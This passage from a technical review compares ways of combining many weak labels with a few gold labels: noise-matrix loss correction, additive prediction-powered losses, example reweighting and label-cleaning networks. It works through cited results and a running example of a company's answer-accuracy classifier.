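In a further test, the weak labels came from a poorly trained network that was right on 40% of CIFAR-10 images. With 500 gold labels (1%), the error was 62.9% for training on gold labels alone, 28.3% for training on all labels uncorrected and 26.9% for Gold Loss Correction. With 5,000 gold labels, correction helped more, lowering the error from 25.9% to 19.2%, but a relabelling method reached 17.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues drew the weak labels at random from the network's probabilities, which they had deliberately flattened, so many of the errors were close to random. A small model that always gives its most likely answer would make more systematic mistakes.

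Most of the benefit of Gold Loss Correction came from its better estimate of the noise matrix. Adding the ordinary loss on gold examples to Patrini and colleagues' method, without improving its matrix, helped on some datasets and hurt on others. On CIFAR-100 with flip noise, the matrix estimated from 25 gold labels per class was accurate enough that substituting the true matrix lowered the average error by less than one percentage point. Gold Loss Correction also had lower error than L2R, the reweighting method, in every setting where Hendrycks and colleagues compared them. On CIFAR-10, its average error was 6.9%, compared with 27.3% for L2R.

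Hendrycks and colleagues had no baseline that trained on weak labels and then gold labels. Their 2018 results show that correction can beat mixing the two by a wide margin, but this is a weaker test than the one Zhu and colleagues later set in *Weaker Than You Think*. Patrini and colleagues did add a gold stage to a corrected model in one experiment on clothing photographs. Nearly all of these networks were also trained without the pretraining that now helps models resist label errors.

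### How many gold labels the matrix needs

A matrix for K classes has K² entries. Each row must add up to 1, which leaves K(K − 1) rates to estimate: 2 for the company, but 9,900 for a task with 100 classes. Hedderich, Zhu and Klakow (2021), in *Analysing the Noise Model Error for Realistic Noisy Label Data*, worked out the error of an estimate made by counting. If the true rate is *M* and the gold set has $n_i$ examples of class *i*, the standard error is

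$$\sqrt{\frac{M(1-M)}{n_i}}$$

If the true rate of an error is 0.1, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.04 with 50 gold examples of the class and 0.13 with 5. With 5 examples, there is also a 59% chance that the error never appears and its estimated rate is zero. The matrix then gives that error zero probability, so a weak label with the error produces a very large loss whenever the model is confident of the right class.

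The company is in a better position because it has 50 gold examples of each class, which give its estimate of the 36% rate a standard error of about 7 points. Even if the estimate were two standard errors too low, at 22%, the corrected model would assign a plainly inaccurate answer only a 19% probability of being accurate and would still reject it.

Noise rates are harder to estimate for rare classes. If only 10% of the company's answers were inaccurate, 100 random gold labels would include about 10 of them, and the standard error would rise to 15 points. Hedderich and colleagues recommend collecting a fixed number of gold examples per class instead. On Estonian text in which most words are not names, random sampling made the error of the matrix about three times as large. A gold budget should allow for the extra reading, since the expert might have to read 500 answers to find 50 inaccurate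 ones. Using the weak labels to find them would distort the estimate, because the sample would include too many inaccurate answers that the small model had already caught.

A better noise matrix produced a better classifier. Across different numbers of gold labels, the correlation between the matrix's expected error and the classifier's score was −0.96 or stronger, even when Hedderich and colleagues held the gold training examples fixed and varied only those used to estimate the matrix. Correction usually improved results, but occasionally made them worse when there were very few gold labels.

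The problem of size is especially severe for language models. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) applies forward correction to the prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word), using a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, the matrix would have 2.5 billion entries, far too many to estimate by counting gold examples.

### When errors depend on the input

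More gold labels will not fix the matrix if its basic assumption is false. For example, the small model that accepts every long answer labels all the long, inaccurate ones "accurate". The prediction that best fits those labels after conversion is a 100% chance of being accurate, so the corrected model accepts every long answer, as an uncorrected one would.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that the ordinary loss on gold examples lets their method handle some dependence on the input. It helps more when gold examples appear more often in training. If they make up 1% of training, the combined loss for long, inaccurate answers is lowest when the model gives them a 98% chance of being accurate, barely below the 99% for mixing without correction. If they fill half of every batch, the figure is 17%, compared with 50% without correction. The matrix helps because it reduces the penalty for disagreeing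 with a weak label of "accurate", so the gold examples can more easily outweigh the weak ones.

Evidence from BERT suggests that the problem is real. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu and colleagues examined the loss on each training example at early stopping. With artificial errors, the loss alone distinguished wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC above 0.9. With errors from keyword rules, the two groups were much harder to separate because BERT fit both at similar rates. Forward correction with the true noise matrix did not make them easier to separate in either case.

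*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) still trains a model through a matrix, then uses that model to correct the weak labels. Another kind of loss correction does not use a matrix.

### Subtracting the error instead of modelling it

Let the developer have *N* weak examples and *n* gold ones, and run the weak labeller on the gold examples too, so that each has both a weak label $\tilde{y}$ and a gold label *y*. The additive loss is

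$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{weak}} \ell(x,\tilde{y}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{gold}} \ell(x,\tilde{y}) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{gold}} \ell(x,y)$$

where ℓ is the ordinary loss. In words, the developer computes the average loss on the weak labels, subtracts the weak-label loss on the gold examples, and adds the true loss there. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, use this loss to train classifiers, with the small difference that their first average also includes the gold examples. Statisticians use the same idea, under the name prediction-powered inference, to estimate quantities such as averages.

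The method needs no model of the errors because, if the gold examples are a random sample from the same pool as the weak ones, the two weak-label averages have the same expected value. They cancel on average and leave only the true loss, whether the errors are random, class-conditional or systematic. Deliberately sending the expert the answers that the small model probably misjudged can help a gold stage, but it breaks this cancellation unless the company reweights the examples to undo the selection.

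The method is easiest to follow for a plain average. In the long-answer example, the small model passes 70% of the 10,000 answers, although only 50% are accurate. Suppose that, among the 100 gold examples, the small model passes 72 and the expert passes 51. The corrected estimate is 70% − 72% + 51% = 49%. Its standard error is about 4 points, compared with 5 points for the gold labels alone. Adding the 10,000 weak labels therefore reduces the standard error as much as adding about 56 gold labels would.

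Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, show what the loss does in training by rewriting it as ordinary training with altered targets. Each weak example keeps its weak label as the target. Each gold example gets

$$\text{target} = \tilde{y} + \frac{N+n}{n}\,(y - \tilde{y})$$

For the company, the multiplier is 101. If the small model labeled a gold example correctly, the target is that label. If it labeled an inaccurate answer as accurate (weak label 1, gold label 0), the target is −100. The pool has 2,000 long, inaccurate answers with a target of 1, and a representative gold set has 20 with a target of −100. The average target across both groups is 0, the correct value, which the corruption matrix could not produce.

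The weakness of this method is that the correction depends on about 20 examples, each with about a hundred times the usual influence. If the gold set happened to contain only 15 long, inaccurate answers, the average target for such answers would be about 0.25. A large network could also memorise the 20 examples. The loss on an example with a target of −100 has no lower limit, so the network could keep reducing it without changing its predictions for any other long answer.

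Zhu, Ding and colleagues found that direct minimisation was unstable, so they multiply the correction by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 over training. In their experiments on detecting objects around self-driving cars, they keep the factor at 0 until the final pass through the data, which makes the procedure much like sequential training.

This procedure beat pooling by 5.5 points on 120,000 photographs in 100 classes, with 20% of the gold labels available. On a smaller version of the dataset with 5 gold labels per class, its accuracy was 4.9%, compared with 4.3% for pooling and 3.9% for gold alone. The baselines were gold alone, weak labels alone and pooling. None of them trained on weak labels and then gold labels, so some of the advantage over pooling may come from the order of training instead of the correction.

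### The limit set by the number of gold labels

An additive correction can also do harm if the weak labels are poor, because the difference between the two weak-label averages adds noise. The usual remedy is to multiply that difference by a weight λ. Setting λ to 0 uses only the gold labels, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. The best λ depends on how closely the weak and gold labels agree, which the developer has to estimate from the same few gold labels.

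Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the price of that estimate. For normally distributed data and a very large pool of weak labels, the weighted correction beats gold alone only if the correlation between weak and gold labels exceeds

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

That is 0.10 for 100 gold labels and 0.35 for 10. The correlation in the long-answer example is about 0.65, so the company could expect to benefit, although its yes-or-no labels only roughly fit the formula. Mani and colleagues studied averages, but they note that the argument also applies to training, where each update uses an average gradient.

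The benefit is also limited. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, unless the gradients from weak and gold labels are perfectly correlated, the variance of these unbiased methods cannot fall below a floor proportional to 1/*n*, however many weak labels the developer adds. In the company's example, the best λ lowers the standard error of the average to 3.8 points, and a million more weak labels would not lower it further. Under this approach, the company's weak labels together can never be worth more than about 75 additional gold labels.

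The way past the floor is to accept some bias. Frankel and colleagues put a weight *a* on the gold labels' correction, where *a* = 1 removes all bias and *a* = 0 trusts the weak labels completely. With plentiful weak labels, the best value is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where *B* is the bias of the weak labels and *S*/*n* is the variance floor. In the example above, the small model overstates the share of accurate answers by 20 points, and *a*\* is 0.97 with 100 gold labels but 0.58 with 5. A developer with hardly any gold labels should therefore tolerate a good deal of the weak labeller's bias. Frankel and colleagues estimate the weights during training and let them change from step to step. Sequential training fits into the same framework as an abrupt version of this schedule, with all the weight on weak labels at first and all of it on gold labels afterwards.

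Su, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Regression via Calibration*, take another approach, using the gold labels to calibrate the weak ones before fitting a model to both. They prove that, for predicting a numerical quantity, the worst-case error can shrink faster than the best rate any method can guarantee in four baseline settings without the additional weak labels.

### Tests on pretrained models

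The additive loss has had some success with large pretrained models. Frankel and colleagues used their version to train language models on preferences, where each label records which of two answers is better. In their largest experiments, they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B, and their method outperformed earlier ways of combining a few human labels with many machine-made ones. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned image generators on a small set of human preferences and a larger set from AI models. The results matched, and occasionally exceeded, those from training only on human labels.

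Other evidence is less encouraging. In *Weakly Supervised Classification with Pre-Trained Models*, Li, Wang and Sugiyama (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, a type of image model, with existing losses for weak supervision. Used naively, these losses made the model overfit severely and degraded the features it had learned in pretraining. The study covers incomplete and inexact labels as well as wrong ones, so it does not directly test forward correction. But losses that subtract terms, such as backward correction and the additive loss, let a flexible model overfit by lowering the loss on a few examples without limit. Li and colleagues got better results by giving the model two output layers and alternating between extracting reliable labels and fine-tuning on them, which makes their method somewhat like relabelling.

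## The case for reweighting or filtering weak examples

Loss correction applies the same error rates to every example of a class, while reweighting gives each weak example its own weight, based on whether learning from it improves the model on gold examples. Gold labels can therefore help the developer find the 8,000 correct labels among the company's 10,000 weak ones. The developer needs no table of error rates and doesn't have to assume that errors depend only on the true class.

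The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of the right labels and removes 60% of the wrong ones. The company then has 7,200 right labels and 800 wrong ones, so the accuracy of its weak labels rises from 80% to 90%. Giving doubtful examples weights between 0 and 1 is more cautious than removing them, since they still have a little influence.

### Learning to reweight, step by step

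Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, introduced L2R, the reweighting method that Zhu and colleagues later compared with a gold stage. Each training step uses a batch of weak examples and a batch of gold ones. Let θ be the model's parameters, $f_i(\theta)$ the loss on weak example *i*, $G(\theta)$ the average loss on the gold batch and α the learning rate. L2R first writes down a trial update in which each weak example has an adjustable weight $\epsilon_i$:

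$$\hat{\theta}(\epsilon) = \theta - \alpha \sum_i \epsilon_i \nabla f_i(\theta)$$

It then calculates how the gold loss after this update would change if $\epsilon_i$ rose slightly above zero:

$$\left.\frac{\partial G(\hat{\theta}(\epsilon))}{\partial \epsilon_i}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\alpha\, \nabla G(\theta) \cdot \nabla f_i(\theta)$$

The dot product on the right is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which means that learning from the weak example would also lower the gold loss. L2R sets negative values to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1:

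$$w_i = \frac{\max(0,\ \nabla G \cdot \nabla f_i)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \nabla G \cdot \nabla f_k)}$$

Finally, it discards the trial and makes the real update with these weights. The next step starts again from zero.

A toy model predicts whether an answer is accurate from its length (1 for long, −1 for short) and its agreement with the company's help pages (from −1 to 1). Both parameters start at zero, so the model gives every answer a 50% chance of being accurate. The gradient for an example is $(p - y)\,x$, where *p* is the predicted probability, *y* is the label (1 for accurate) and *x* holds the features. The gold batch has two long answers, an accurate one that agrees with the help pages and an inaccurate one that contradicts them. Their gradients are (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which average to (0, −0.5).

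| Weak example | Features | Weak label | Gradient | Dot product with gold gradient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, inaccurate | (1, −1) | Accurate (wrong) | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.25 | 0 |
| Short, inaccurate | (−1, −0.5) | Inaccurate (right) | (−0.5, −0.25) | 0.125 | 1/3 |
| Long, accurate | (1, 1) | Accurate (right) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | 2/3 |

The mislabelled example gets no weight. With a learning rate of 1, the weighted update lowers the average gold loss from 0.69 to 0.54, while equal weights would lower it only to 0.68. But the model now gives the inaccurate gold answer a 52% chance of being accurate, slightly more than before, because both remaining weak examples link length with accuracy.

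The same problem could affect the company's full dataset. If the small model accepts every long answer, a perfect filter would remove its 2,000 mistakes and leave only accurate long answers. A model could then fit the remaining labels perfectly and still accept every long answer. Weights can shrink a wrong label's influence but can't reverse it unless they are negative, and Ren and colleagues rule out negative weights because they usually make training unstable. The model would have to learn what makes a long answer inaccurate from the short answers or from the gold examples, which L2R also trains on.

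### L2R against a gold stage

Ren and colleagues compared L2R with sequential training, which Hendrycks and colleagues did not. In one test on CIFAR-10, they changed 40% of the training labels to random wrong classes and provided 1,000 gold images. L2R reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for training on weak labels and then gold labels, and 46.6% for gold labels alone. On CIFAR-100, L2R scored 61.3% and sequential training scored 54.5%.

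Little of that advantage on CIFAR-10 came from finding the right labels. When Ren and colleagues gave the weak examples random weights and then fine-tuned on the gold images, accuracy was 86.6%. They suggest that random weights act as a strong regularizer, making it harder for a network to memorise its training data. On CIFAR-100, L2R kept a lead of about three points over the same procedure, which reached 58.5%.

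Another test changed 40% of the labels to a single "background" class and used 10 gold images per class. On CIFAR-10, L2R scored 86.7%. Training on weak labels and then gold labels scored 82.8% when the weak stage ran to the end and 85.2% when it stopped early, only 1.5 points below L2R. On CIFAR-100, the gap was about four points even with early stopping.

These networks had no pretraining, and their label errors were artificial. Zhu and colleagues used a pretrained model and labels from keyword rules, and found that L2R had no lasting advantage once both models had a gold stage. This may be because pretraining already gives a model much of the resistance to wrong labels that L2R adds to an untrained network, though neither paper tests this directly.

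### Learning the weighting function

L2R's weights can fluctuate from step to step because it computes them afresh each time. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) trains a small network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, to turn an example's current loss into a weight between 0 and 1. The trial update works as in L2R, but the gold loss adjusts the parameters of the weighting network, which carry over to the next step. When label errors were random, the network learned to give less weight to examples with a higher loss. On a million clothing photographs with labels from sellers' descriptions, it learned weights that rise with the loss and then fall, favouring moderately hard examples over easy ones and probable mistakes.

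With 1,000 gold images and 40% of CIFAR-10 labels randomised, Meta-Weight-Net scored 89.3%, Gold Loss Correction 88.3%, L2R 86.9% and sequential training 80.5%. Gold Loss Correction beat Meta-Weight-Net, by 88.9% to 87.5%, only when 40% of labels had flipped to two particular wrong classes, which is the kind of error its matrix describes best. When all the labels were correct, reweighting did some harm, with L2R scoring 92.4% compared with 95.7% for the network fine-tuned on gold images.

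The weighting network receives only the loss, so it gives the same weight to any two examples with the same loss. This is a weakness when the errors are like those from keyword rules, because BERT fit those errors at about the same rate as correct labels.

### Scaling updates by confidence

A network that also takes the input could learn that the small model's approvals are unreliable on long answers. In *Learning to Learn from Weak Supervision by Full Supervision*, Dehghani, Severyn and colleagues (2017) train two networks that share the layers representing the text. The target network learns the task from weak labels. The confidence network takes an example and its weak label $\tilde{y}$ and estimates how reliable the label is.

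The confidence network learns from gold examples that the weak labeller has also labelled. For ranking tasks, Dehghani, Severyn and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Your Teacher's Mistakes*, a longer paper on the same method, set its target to $c = 1 - |y - \tilde{y}|$, and they average the same difference over the classes for classification. If the small model and the expert agree on 80 of the company's 100 gold answers, those 80 have a target of 1 and the other 20 a target of 0. The estimate then scales each weak example's contribution to the target network's update:

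$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} c(x_i, \tilde{y}_i)\, \nabla \ell(x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

Here *b* is the batch size and η is the learning rate. Training alternates at random between the two networks, for example with one gold batch for every ten weak ones. The gold labels therefore affect the shared layers but never directly train the layers that make the final prediction.

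Dehghani and colleagues also tried training those final layers on gold labels as part of the alternation. On a news-search task, this did worse than training on weak labels and then fine-tuning on gold ones. They concluded that switching between the two kinds of label interferes with training the final layers and that separate stages avoid the problem, which is consistent with the case against mixing.

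They favor weights over new labels, arguing that a bad weight changes only the size of an update, while a bad new label can change its direction. However, the distinction matters less in a task with two classes, since detecting that a label is wrong also reveals the right one. The confidence network would have to do much of the company's task itself to separate right from wrong approvals of long answers. If it can't, it will give all of those approvals a middling weight.

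### Fidelity-Weighted Learning

The sequel, Dehghani, Mehrjou and colleagues (2017), in *Fidelity-Weighted Learning*, combines weights with relabelling. A student network first trains on the weak labels. The researchers then fit a Gaussian process to the gold examples, using the student's own representation of the inputs. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, and the uncertainty grows with distance from the examples it has seen. Finally, the student trains on the Gaussian process's predictions for all the data, with each learning step multiplied by

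$$\exp(-\beta\,\Sigma(x))$$

where $\Sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty and β is a setting that the developer chooses. With β = 1, an uncertainty of 0.1 leaves 90% of the step and an uncertainty of 2 leaves 14%. Far from any gold example, the student therefore mostly keeps what it learned from the weak labels.

Both methods beat weak training followed by gold fine-tuning on every dataset. SemEval-14 and SemEval-15 test sentiment classification of tweets, scored by F1 averaged over classes. Robust04 (news) and ClueWeb (web pages) test document search, scored by mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents rank higher.

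| Test set | Gold alone | Weak, then gold | Confidence network | Fidelity-weighted, without confidence | Fidelity-weighted, in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-14 | 0.631 | 0.708 | 0.736 | 0.720 | 0.747 |
| SemEval-15 | 0.581 | 0.644 | 0.663 | 0.659 | 0.683 |
| Robust04 | 0.179 | 0.281–0.283 | 0.302 | 0.298 | 0.312 |
| ClueWeb | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.139 | 0.147 |

The column without confidence shows the effect of relabelling alone. Adding the confidence weights accounts for 46% to 69% of the full method's gain over sequential training.

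This is the best direct evidence for reweighting over a gold stage, but scaling all weak updates equally may explain part of the gain. Dehghani and colleagues also tried multiplying every weak update by the same constant before an ordinary gold stage. This improved on the standard sequence on three of the four test sets, raising the SemEval-14 score from 0.708 to 0.717. They did not test confidence-scaled training followed by an ordinary gold stage, which would show most clearly whether the confidence weights still help after gold training.

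The gold sets were also much larger than the company's. The tweet classifier had about 11,400 gold tweets for training and 3,813 for validation. The search tasks had 250 and 200 queries, each with many judged documents. Even with this much gold data, the confidence network depended on the layers it shared with the target network. When Dehghani and colleagues trained it separately, the score on Robust04 fell to 0.272, below the score for sequential training. The company's confidence network would have only about 20 examples of wrong labels to learn from. A pretrained model would provide a much better representation than these small networks had, but it would help the gold stage too.

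### Three phases of reweighting

The weights in these methods change as the model learns. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out how, for a simplified method in which every weak example has its own weight. The weight starts at 1/2 and stays between 0 and 1. After each trial update, it moves in the direction that lowers the gold loss, and the model then trains with the new weights. To a close approximation, the change in the weight of example *i* is proportional to

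$$e_i \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{gold}} K(x_i, x_j)\, e_j$$

where *e* is the model's prediction minus the label, and *K* measures how similarly two inputs affect the network's parameters. The labels are +1 and −1 and the predictions start at 0, so each *e* begins as the label with its sign reversed. A weak example therefore gains weight if it resembles gold examples with the same label and loses weight if it resembles those with the opposite label.

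In the first phase, the weights align with the gold set until correct labels have a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0. With *m* gold examples, this takes about $1 + 1/(m\alpha\eta\gamma)$ steps, where α and η are the learning rates for the weights and the model, and γ is the minimum strength of the similarities. In the second phase, the method filters out the wrong labels by keeping their weights at 0 while the model learns from the correct ones. The third phase begins when the gold errors are close to zero. Every term in the sum contains a gold error $e_j$, so the signal becomes smaller than the approximation errors, and nothing guarantees that wrong labels will keep a weight of 0.

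The theorem proves that the guarantee ends, but it doesn't prove that filtering must fail. In an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, the weights of wrongly labelled examples drifted slightly and slowly away from zero. Results for Meta-Weight-Net are consistent with the same explanation. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised, its accuracy peaked at 85.6% during training but fell to 74.5% by the end. To get the higher accuracy, a developer would need a way to tell when to stop training.

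The assumptions are strict. The network is fully connected and very wide, with a smooth activation function and an output layer that starts at zero. There are two classes, and the loss is the squared error. The model's learning rate is small, and the learning rate for the weights is inversely proportional to it. The most important assumption is that *K* is above γ for any two inputs of the same true class and below −γ for any two of different classes. Zhang and colleagues show that this condition can hold after a constant is subtracted from every similarity, and the similarities they report for the digits fit this weaker version.

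The theorem needs no assumption about the pattern of label errors because it relies entirely on similarities between examples. But it assumes that a long, inaccurate answer resembles short, inaccurate answers more than long, accurate ones, which excludes the company's hardest case. If the network's measure of similarity depends mostly on length, a wrongly approved long answer will resemble the accurate long answers in the gold set, and its weight may rise.

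### A cheaper method that does not use the gold loss

Zhang and colleagues used their analysis to design Feature-Based Reweighting, which compares examples directly. It takes the features from the network's second-to-last layer, subtracts their average over the gold set, and computes the similarity between each weak example and each gold one. It then subtracts the weak example's average similarity to its second-closest class, so that only the closest class stands out. Similarity to gold examples with the same label raises the weak example's weight, and similarity to those with other labels lowers it.

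The formula doesn't use the model's errors on the gold set, so the signal doesn't vanish when the model fits that set. With 2,000 gold images, the method reached 87.0% on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels randomised, a little better than Meta-Weight-Net at its best point. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels shifted to a related class, it scored 73.2%, compared with 61.7% for the strongest earlier method tested. The gains were smaller on labels from human annotators, where it scored 85.6% against 83.8% on the least accurate set for CIFAR-10, and 64.7% against 61.2% on CIFAR-100. None of the baselines was fine-tuned on the 2,000 gold images, so these results don't show whether the method beats fine-tuning on gold labels after training on weak ones.

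### What this implies for small gold sets

A large pretrained model can fit 100 gold examples after seeing them only a few times. If its average error on them falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the signal that sets the example weights becomes about 50 times weaker, even though the model may still get many other answers wrong. L2R may speed up this fitting because a gold example in the training batch also contributes to the gold gradient, so its own gradient tends to match the gold gradient and it often gets a high weight. L2R also rescales the example weights at every step, so they would not shrink as the signal weakened, but would depend more and more on the gold examples the model still got slightly wrong.

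The alignment phase may also take longer with fewer gold examples, because *m* is in the denominator of the formula for its length. A small gold set could therefore make filtering start later and end sooner.

Zhang and colleagues note that the weight updates are easily disturbed when the gold set is small, but they did not test this by varying its size. The one direct test, by Ren and colleagues, was more favourable to reweighting. They changed 40% of CIFAR-10 labels to a single class and trained L2R with different numbers of gold images. Using only 15 lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and using more than 100 did not improve it further. Fine-tuning did much worse with 15 images and caught up at about 1,000. However, the network had no pretraining and the errors had a very simple pattern, so a few gold images may have been enough to expose it.

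In an experiment with a language model, reweighting usually worked better without gold labels, which raises a different doubt about their value. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on preference labels, flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of them at random, and trained a weighting network similar to Meta-Weight-Net. At every noise rate, on both summaries and dialogue, the version guided by gold labels won more comparisons against standard training than it lost. But a version with no gold labels had a better balance of wins and losses in five of the six settings. Its weights were chosen to keep the model's preferences consistent when the prompt was translated into Chinese and back.

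Qu and colleagues suggest that a small gold set may not represent the full range of preferences, even when its labels are correct. The weights in their version without gold data became less informative as label errors increased. On summaries, correct labels had an average weight 0.38 higher than wrong ones when 20% of labels were flipped, but only 0.15 higher when 40% were. On dialogue with 40% flipped, the gap was 0.02. They did not compare either version with a gold fine-tuning stage.

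### The cost of computing weights

Ren and colleagues estimate that L2R takes about three times as long as ordinary training. Their gold fine-tuning stage added only 5,000 steps to runs of 60,000 or 80,000 steps, an increase of about 6% to 8%.

For the company, whether L2R adds more compute than a gold stage depends on how long the gold stage is. If the weak stage lasts 625 steps, the limit that Mallen and Belrose set, L2R adds the equivalent of about 1,250 steps. Fifty passes through 50 gold examples would take only 100 steps, but the fixed gold stage of 6,000 steps that Zhu and colleagues used would take more compute than L2R.

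Newer methods need less computation. Qu and colleagues shift only the model's LoRA weights slightly along the gold gradient, first forwards and then backwards, and measure how each weak example's loss changes. This approximates the dot product in L2R without differentiating through the trial update. Feature-Based Reweighting needs little more than one matrix multiplication per batch, plus the features of the gold examples.

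Ren and colleagues argue that the extra computing is worthwhile because L2R needed no early stopping and no schedule for fine-tuning. For a developer with 100 gold labels, that could matter more than the extra computing, since tuning those choices uses up gold labels. But Meta-Weight-Net lost 11 points between its peak and the end of training, so a developer can't assume that every reweighting method works without a stopping rule.

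## The case for relabelling, alone or before a gold stage

Reweighting can remove a wrong label's influence but can't correct the label. Even a perfect filter would leave the company with no long answers marked "inaccurate". Relabelling would provide these examples by correcting the small model's mistakes.

The filter described earlier, which keeps 90% of the right labels and removes 60% of the wrong ones, leaves 7,200 right labels and 800 wrong ones. In a task with two classes, the company could reverse the rejected labels instead of dropping them. It would have 8,400 right labels and 1,600 wrong ones, an accuracy of 84% instead of 90%. But 1,200 of the 2,000 long, inaccurate answers would have the right label. A model that can recognise such answers and learns their most common label would reject them.

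Relabelling is risky because most weak labels are already right, which leaves more labels to spoil than to fix. With 8,000 right labels and 2,000 wrong ones, a corrector that fixes 60% of the wrong labels must spoil fewer than 15% of the right ones to raise overall accuracy. The company would have to train that corrector on 100 gold labels, only about 20 of which differ from the small model's labels.

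Some researchers favour relabelling the weak data, training on it, and still finishing on the gold labels. They use the gold labels twice, first to train the corrector and later to train the model itself. This is worth the extra work only if the corrector learns something from the gold labels that the model would miss in a gold stage.

### A network that cleans labels

In *Learning From Noisy Large-Scale Datasets With Minimal Supervision* (2017), Veit, Alldrin and colleagues argued that ordinary gold fine-tuning wastes information. They used gold labels to learn how the weak labels go wrong, then applied that knowledge to the whole weak dataset.

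The data came from Open Images, a collection of about 9 million photographs that an image classifier had given 79 million labels from 6,012 classes. About 27% of the labels that people checked were false. The gold set contained about 40,000 photographs with both the classifier's labels and human verdicts on those labels. At about 12 labels per photograph, that is roughly half a million verdicts.

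A shared network turns each photograph *x* into features $f(x)$, which feed two smaller networks. The cleaning network also receives the weak labels $\tilde{y}$, a list with a 1 for each class that the labeller assigned and a 0 for every other class. It compresses the labels and the features, combines them, and produces a change *g* to each label. The cleaned labels are

$$\hat{c} = \text{clip}\big(\tilde{y} + g(\tilde{y}, f(x)),\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

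where clipping keeps every value between 0 and 1. Adding the weak labels back means that the network has to learn only the corrections, and that it leaves labels alone until gold examples teach it otherwise.

The photograph and its other labels both help to correct a label in ways that a corruption matrix can't. The label "coconut" can refer to a drink, a fruit or a tree, and the photograph helps to tell which. The other labels reveal patterns in the labeller's output, such as its tagging of most sports photographs with both "ball game" and "team sport".

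The cleaning network learns by reducing the absolute difference between its output and the human labels on gold photographs. The image classifier trains on the cleaned labels for weak photographs and the human labels for gold ones, with nine weak photographs for each gold one. The classifier's loss can't alter the cleaned labels, because otherwise the two networks' outputs could match perfectly if both predicted no labels at all.

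Veit and colleagues directly compared this method with a gold stage. They started every variant from the same network, already trained on the weak labels, and trained it for another 4 million batches. They measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks true labels above false ones, and calculated it in two ways. The pooled score is based on a ranking of all labels together, so common classes dominate it. The class average gives "honda nsx", with 70 annotations, as much weight as "vehicle", with more than 900,000.

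| Training after the weak stage | Pooled score | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.82 | 61.82 |
| Gold only | 85.88 | 61.53 |
| 1 part gold to 9 parts weak, uncorrected | 84.80 | 61.90 |
| Cleaning network, trained beforehand | 87.68 | 62.36 |
| Cleaning network, trained jointly | 87.67 | 62.38 |

The gold stage improved the pooled score but lowered the class average, so it helped some very common classes while harming many others. Veit and colleagues attribute the harm to overfitting, since many classes had few gold examples. Cleaning improved both scores. The mixture is the most useful control because it used the same ratio of gold to weak photographs as the cleaning run, but without cleaning. Its pooled score was almost three points lower than with cleaning.

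Veit and colleagues sorted all 6,012 classes by frequency and divided them into ten equal groups to see which benefited. Compared with the original network, cleaning helped most with the most common classes. It also helped across nearly all of the remaining range, including the very rarest classes, but not with a small subset of rare ones.

The gold stage in this comparison was not strong. It trained only the network's last layer and, if the batches stayed at 32 photographs, passed through the gold set about 3,000 times. A shorter stage might have done less damage to rare classes. The test also covered only labels that the weak labeller had proposed, so a model could score better by removing false labels but not by finding missing ones. Veit and colleagues did not follow cleaning with a gold-only stage, so their results favour relabelling over that stage but don't show how well the two would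 work together.

### Relabelling emails

A second direct comparison also favours relabelling. *Learning with Weak Supervision for Email Intent Detection* (Shu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) trained classifiers to recognise requests for information, proposals to meet and promises to act. The weak labels came from users' later actions. For example, an email counted as a request for information if someone replied to it with an attachment. A manual check found that these labels were right only 63% to 71% of the time.

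The Hydra method first trains a model with Gold Loss Correction and uses it to relabel the weakly labelled emails. A new network then learns from both sets, with separate output layers for gold and relabelled emails, and starts with the relabelled emails it fits most easily. With 474 to 1,800 gold training labels, Hydra's average accuracy was about 72%, compared with 68% for Gold Loss Correction alone and 66% for training on weak labels and then gold ones.

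Relabelling accounts for only part of that lead, since Hydra still scored about 69% without it. The networks were also small, one averaging word vectors and the other processing the words in sequence, and neither was a pretrained language model.

### Meta label correction

Veit and colleagues needed gold examples that also had weak labels. Meta label correction (MLC) doesn't need both labels on the same example. In *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning*, Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais (2019) judge the corrected labels by how well a model trained on them does on gold examples.

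MLC trains two models. The corrector $g_\alpha$ takes a weak label $\tilde{y}$ and the main model's features $h(x)$ for the example, and outputs a probability for every class. The main model $f_w$ learns from those probabilities. Training has two levels:

$$\min_\alpha\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{gold}}\big[\ell(y, f_{w^*(\alpha)}(x))\big], \qquad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{weak}}\big[\ell(g_\alpha(h(x), \tilde{y}), f_w(x))\big]$$

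The right-hand expression selects the main model that best fits the corrected labels, and the left-hand one selects the corrector whose main model has the lowest loss on gold examples.

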